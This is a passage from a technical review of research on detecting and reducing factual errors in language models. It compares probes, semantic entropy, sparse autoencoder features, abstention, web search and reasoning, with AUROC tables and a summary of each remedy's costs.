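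Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on stable and unstable errors separately. They sampled 15 answers per question at that temperature from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An error counted as stable if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's most likely answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. These are the ranges of AUROC over the four models and two sets:

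| Detector | Stable errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's vectors | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on stable errors, because the researchers defined them as errors whose samples all agree. The other detectors also did worse on these errors, though the definition didn't guarantee that they would.

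In a comparison of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, unstable errors became much rarer as size increased, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Some of these stable "errors" might be right answers that the answer key marks wrong, and larger models wouldn't eliminate those.

Stable errors and mixed facts are not the same. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of stable errors open, but suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. A model can also repeat one default guess about people it has learned nothing about, as Saynova and colleagues found with invented names. And a model that mixes facts can alternate between answers, such as "Chicago" and "Honolulu". Stable errors and mixed facts probably overlap somewhat, though, because in Cheang and colleagues' tests, agreement among five answers detected unassociated errors much better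 than associated ones.

### Detectors that use the model's vectors

Many earlier probes used the vector at the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe at those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.71 at the last token.

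They then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but rarely better than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as answering trivia questions and naming the actors in films. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will do on a different kind of task.

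Orgad and colleagues also sorted errors on TriviaQA by sampling 30 answers per question, and trained probes to identify each type. The probes detected questions with more than ten different answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. They were much worse at detecting questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. This sorting doesn't separate missing from mixed facts, because a repeated wrong answer could come from either.

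Long answers are harder to check, since one paragraph may contain both true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors that score every token as the model writes it. To get training data, they had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in them and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the labels, and a stronger version that also trains small additions to the model's weights. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

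| | Long answers on many topics | Long medical answers | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

When set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the stronger probe caught 72% of unsupported ones in the long answers on many topics. The TriviaQA test was easier because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

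The method targets invented details, so it should suit missing facts best. Obeso and colleagues warn that many errors falsely connect real things, which leaves no invented item to flag. Chicago, for example, is a real city even when it is the wrong answer. The labels cover some errors of this kind, because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase. But the reported scores don't separate these errors from inventions, so a score of 0.90 doesn't show how often the probe would catch a true fact attached to the wrong person.

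Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, came closer to a detector for mixed facts. They ran a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B and measured how far each answer's features lay from the average for correct answers. The gap between wrong and right answers grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. (Vectors tend to get longer in later layers, which may account for part of this growth.) They then scored the features in those layers by

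score = activity × (support for the wrong answer − support for the right answer)

A simple classifier using the 100 highest-scoring features had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The best rival method scored 0.84 and 0.79, so the advantage nearly disappeared on new kinds of question. The TriviaQA result is uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 0.84. Each run takes about 2.3 times as much computation with the detector.

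One feature in layer 23 was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Nine of the ten examples on which it was most active were errors. Another feature, in layer 27, was active when the model answered "1993" to questions about various years, which looks more like a default guess. This is promising evidence that different faults activate different features. But Chen and colleagues chose these features partly because most of the examples that activated them most strongly were errors, and they leave testing whether changing the features stops the errors to future work. Half of their HaluEval errors involve numbers and half involve names, and either half could contain both missing and mixed facts.

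A developer could try combining such a detector with the entity-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the same model. A likely error about an unfamiliar name would suggest that the fact is missing, while one about a familiar name could mean that the fact is either missing or mixed up with another.

### When the fact is missing

Declining to answer avoids a false answer, but an imperfect detector will also withhold right answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Their system stopped the answer and substituted "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold.

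Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds strict enough to reduce errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the method isn't yet practical.

This loss is surprisingly large for a probe that wrongly flags only 10% of supported items in long answers. One possible reason is that a single high-scoring token can stop the whole answer. Another is that SimpleQA contains many facts that the model barely recalls, and its vectors for those facts may look much like its vectors when it guesses.

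Training the model to decline also reduces the number of correct answers, by nearly 30% in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that they noticed by chance that some versions of their probe training made models more likely to admit uncertainty.

By looking a fact up, a model can answer a question it would otherwise decline, provided that some page states the fact and the page is about the right subject. Either condition can fail for obscure people. A search for "Brenda Johnston" may return pages about several people with that name but none about the one the user means. A model with no stored facts about her has little basis for rejecting those pages, so the search can lead it to replace a missing fact with one about someone else.

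Searching for a fact can also return the wrong answer when the subject shares a name with someone more famous. A search for Michael Jordan's birthplace is likely to return pages about the basketball player, even if the user means the computer scientist. The model can then accurately copy the wrong person's birthplace, and a check that only compares the answer with the page will pass it. It would be safer to use the birthplace only if other details on the page, such as profession and dates, match the person the user means.

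Even the right text doesn't guarantee a right answer, as Llama-2's errors on the film questions showed.

Training a model on the fact removes the need to search for it each time, but Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that this can damage other knowledge. Yu and colleagues' repair usually did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning.

### When facts are mixed

If a model neglects one condition in a question, CoDA can strengthen that condition's effect without any training. When people share a name, the user can often get the same effect by putting a detail such as the person's profession before the name.

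Comparing several answers to the same question helps when the model occasionally gives the right one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to pick the one most likely to be right. For the Mistral model, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where right and wrong answers were about equally common. It made little difference on questions the model already mostly got right. The researchers present this as a way to diagnose errors rather than a finished remedy.

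If all 30 samples are "Chicago", no method of choosing among them can help. Other candidates would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a list of cities. The hidden knowledge reported in *Inside-Out* suggests this would sometimes work.

A second model provides another kind of comparison because it may have learned different associations in training. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's vectors.

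On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's own probe detected the model's stable errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama model's probe scored 0.874 alone, so much of its benefit may come from encoding more scientific facts. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination gave the original model no weight, so a developer might do better to ask the larger model the question instead.

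Checking a claim against a source avoids relying on the model's own associations, but the check can also be wrong. Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages to test their labelling method. Claude 4 Sonnet with web search found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. On a separate sample of 50 items, its labels matched a human's 84% of the time. Wikipedia passages are probably fairly easy to check, so source checks on obscure subjects could well be less accurate.

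### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts it has stored, even when the question asks for a single date or name and has no steps to work through.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning switched on or off. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions made from templates. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one was right. Reasoning raised that chance for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gains were often smaller on the first attempt, which is usually the only answer a user gets.

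Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its first-attempt accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase once helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

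The other part comes from facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain measured over many samples.

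The recalled facts may themselves be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked them by web search. These are the shares of right final answers:

| | All recalled facts correct | At least one recalled fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficult questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the table overstates the effect of a false fact. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question and still found a gap. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. However, some points rest on as few as ten samples per group, and random variation in such small groups can lower the slope by itself. The researchers also didn't insert false facts into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, so the causal claim is plausible but not established.

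Selecting only reasoning in which every recalled fact was correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this selection requires a web search for every fact, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly instead.

Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning helps most with rare facts and reversed questions. They also consider a model's correct answers less reliable when it hasn't stored the fact, because it may have inferred or guessed them. Neither team sorted errors into missing and mixed facts. Reasoning might either help or hurt when facts are mixed. If a model is asked where Obama was born, recalling that he grew up in Hawaii should make "Honolulu" more likely, but recalling his career in Illinois could make "Chicago" more likely.

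Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, but didn't help with mathematics. The paper also reports that rewarding right answers in reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more of what they have stored.

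### Remedies and their costs

Several of the remedies have only been tested on mixtures of errors, so the table lists those separately.

| Fault | Remedy | Models tested | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Training to decline (Cheang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | Withheld nearly 30% of previously correct answers |
| Missing fact | Training on unknown facts (Dimakopoulos and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B | Accuracy on other questions about half that after training on known facts |
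| Stored fact that the model can't recall directly | Reasoning first (Calderon and colleagues) | 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | More computation, and many stored facts still out of reach |
| Mixed fact, neglected condition | CoDA (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Small losses on some general tests |
| Mixed fact, ambiguous name | A hint such as "company" (Sedova and colleagues) | Six models, including GPT-4o | The user must know that the name is ambiguous |
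| Faults not separated | Stopping when a probe signals an error (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B and others | About half of the correct answers |
| Faults not separated | Choosing among 30 answers with a probe (Orgad and colleagues) | Mistral-7B and others | 30 samples per question, and labelled training data |
| Faults not separated | Adding a probe on a second model (Tan and colleagues) | Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | Running a second model, and labelled training data |
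| Faults not separated | Checking by web search (Obeso and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet as the checker | Missed 19% of planted errors and flagged 16% of unchanged items |
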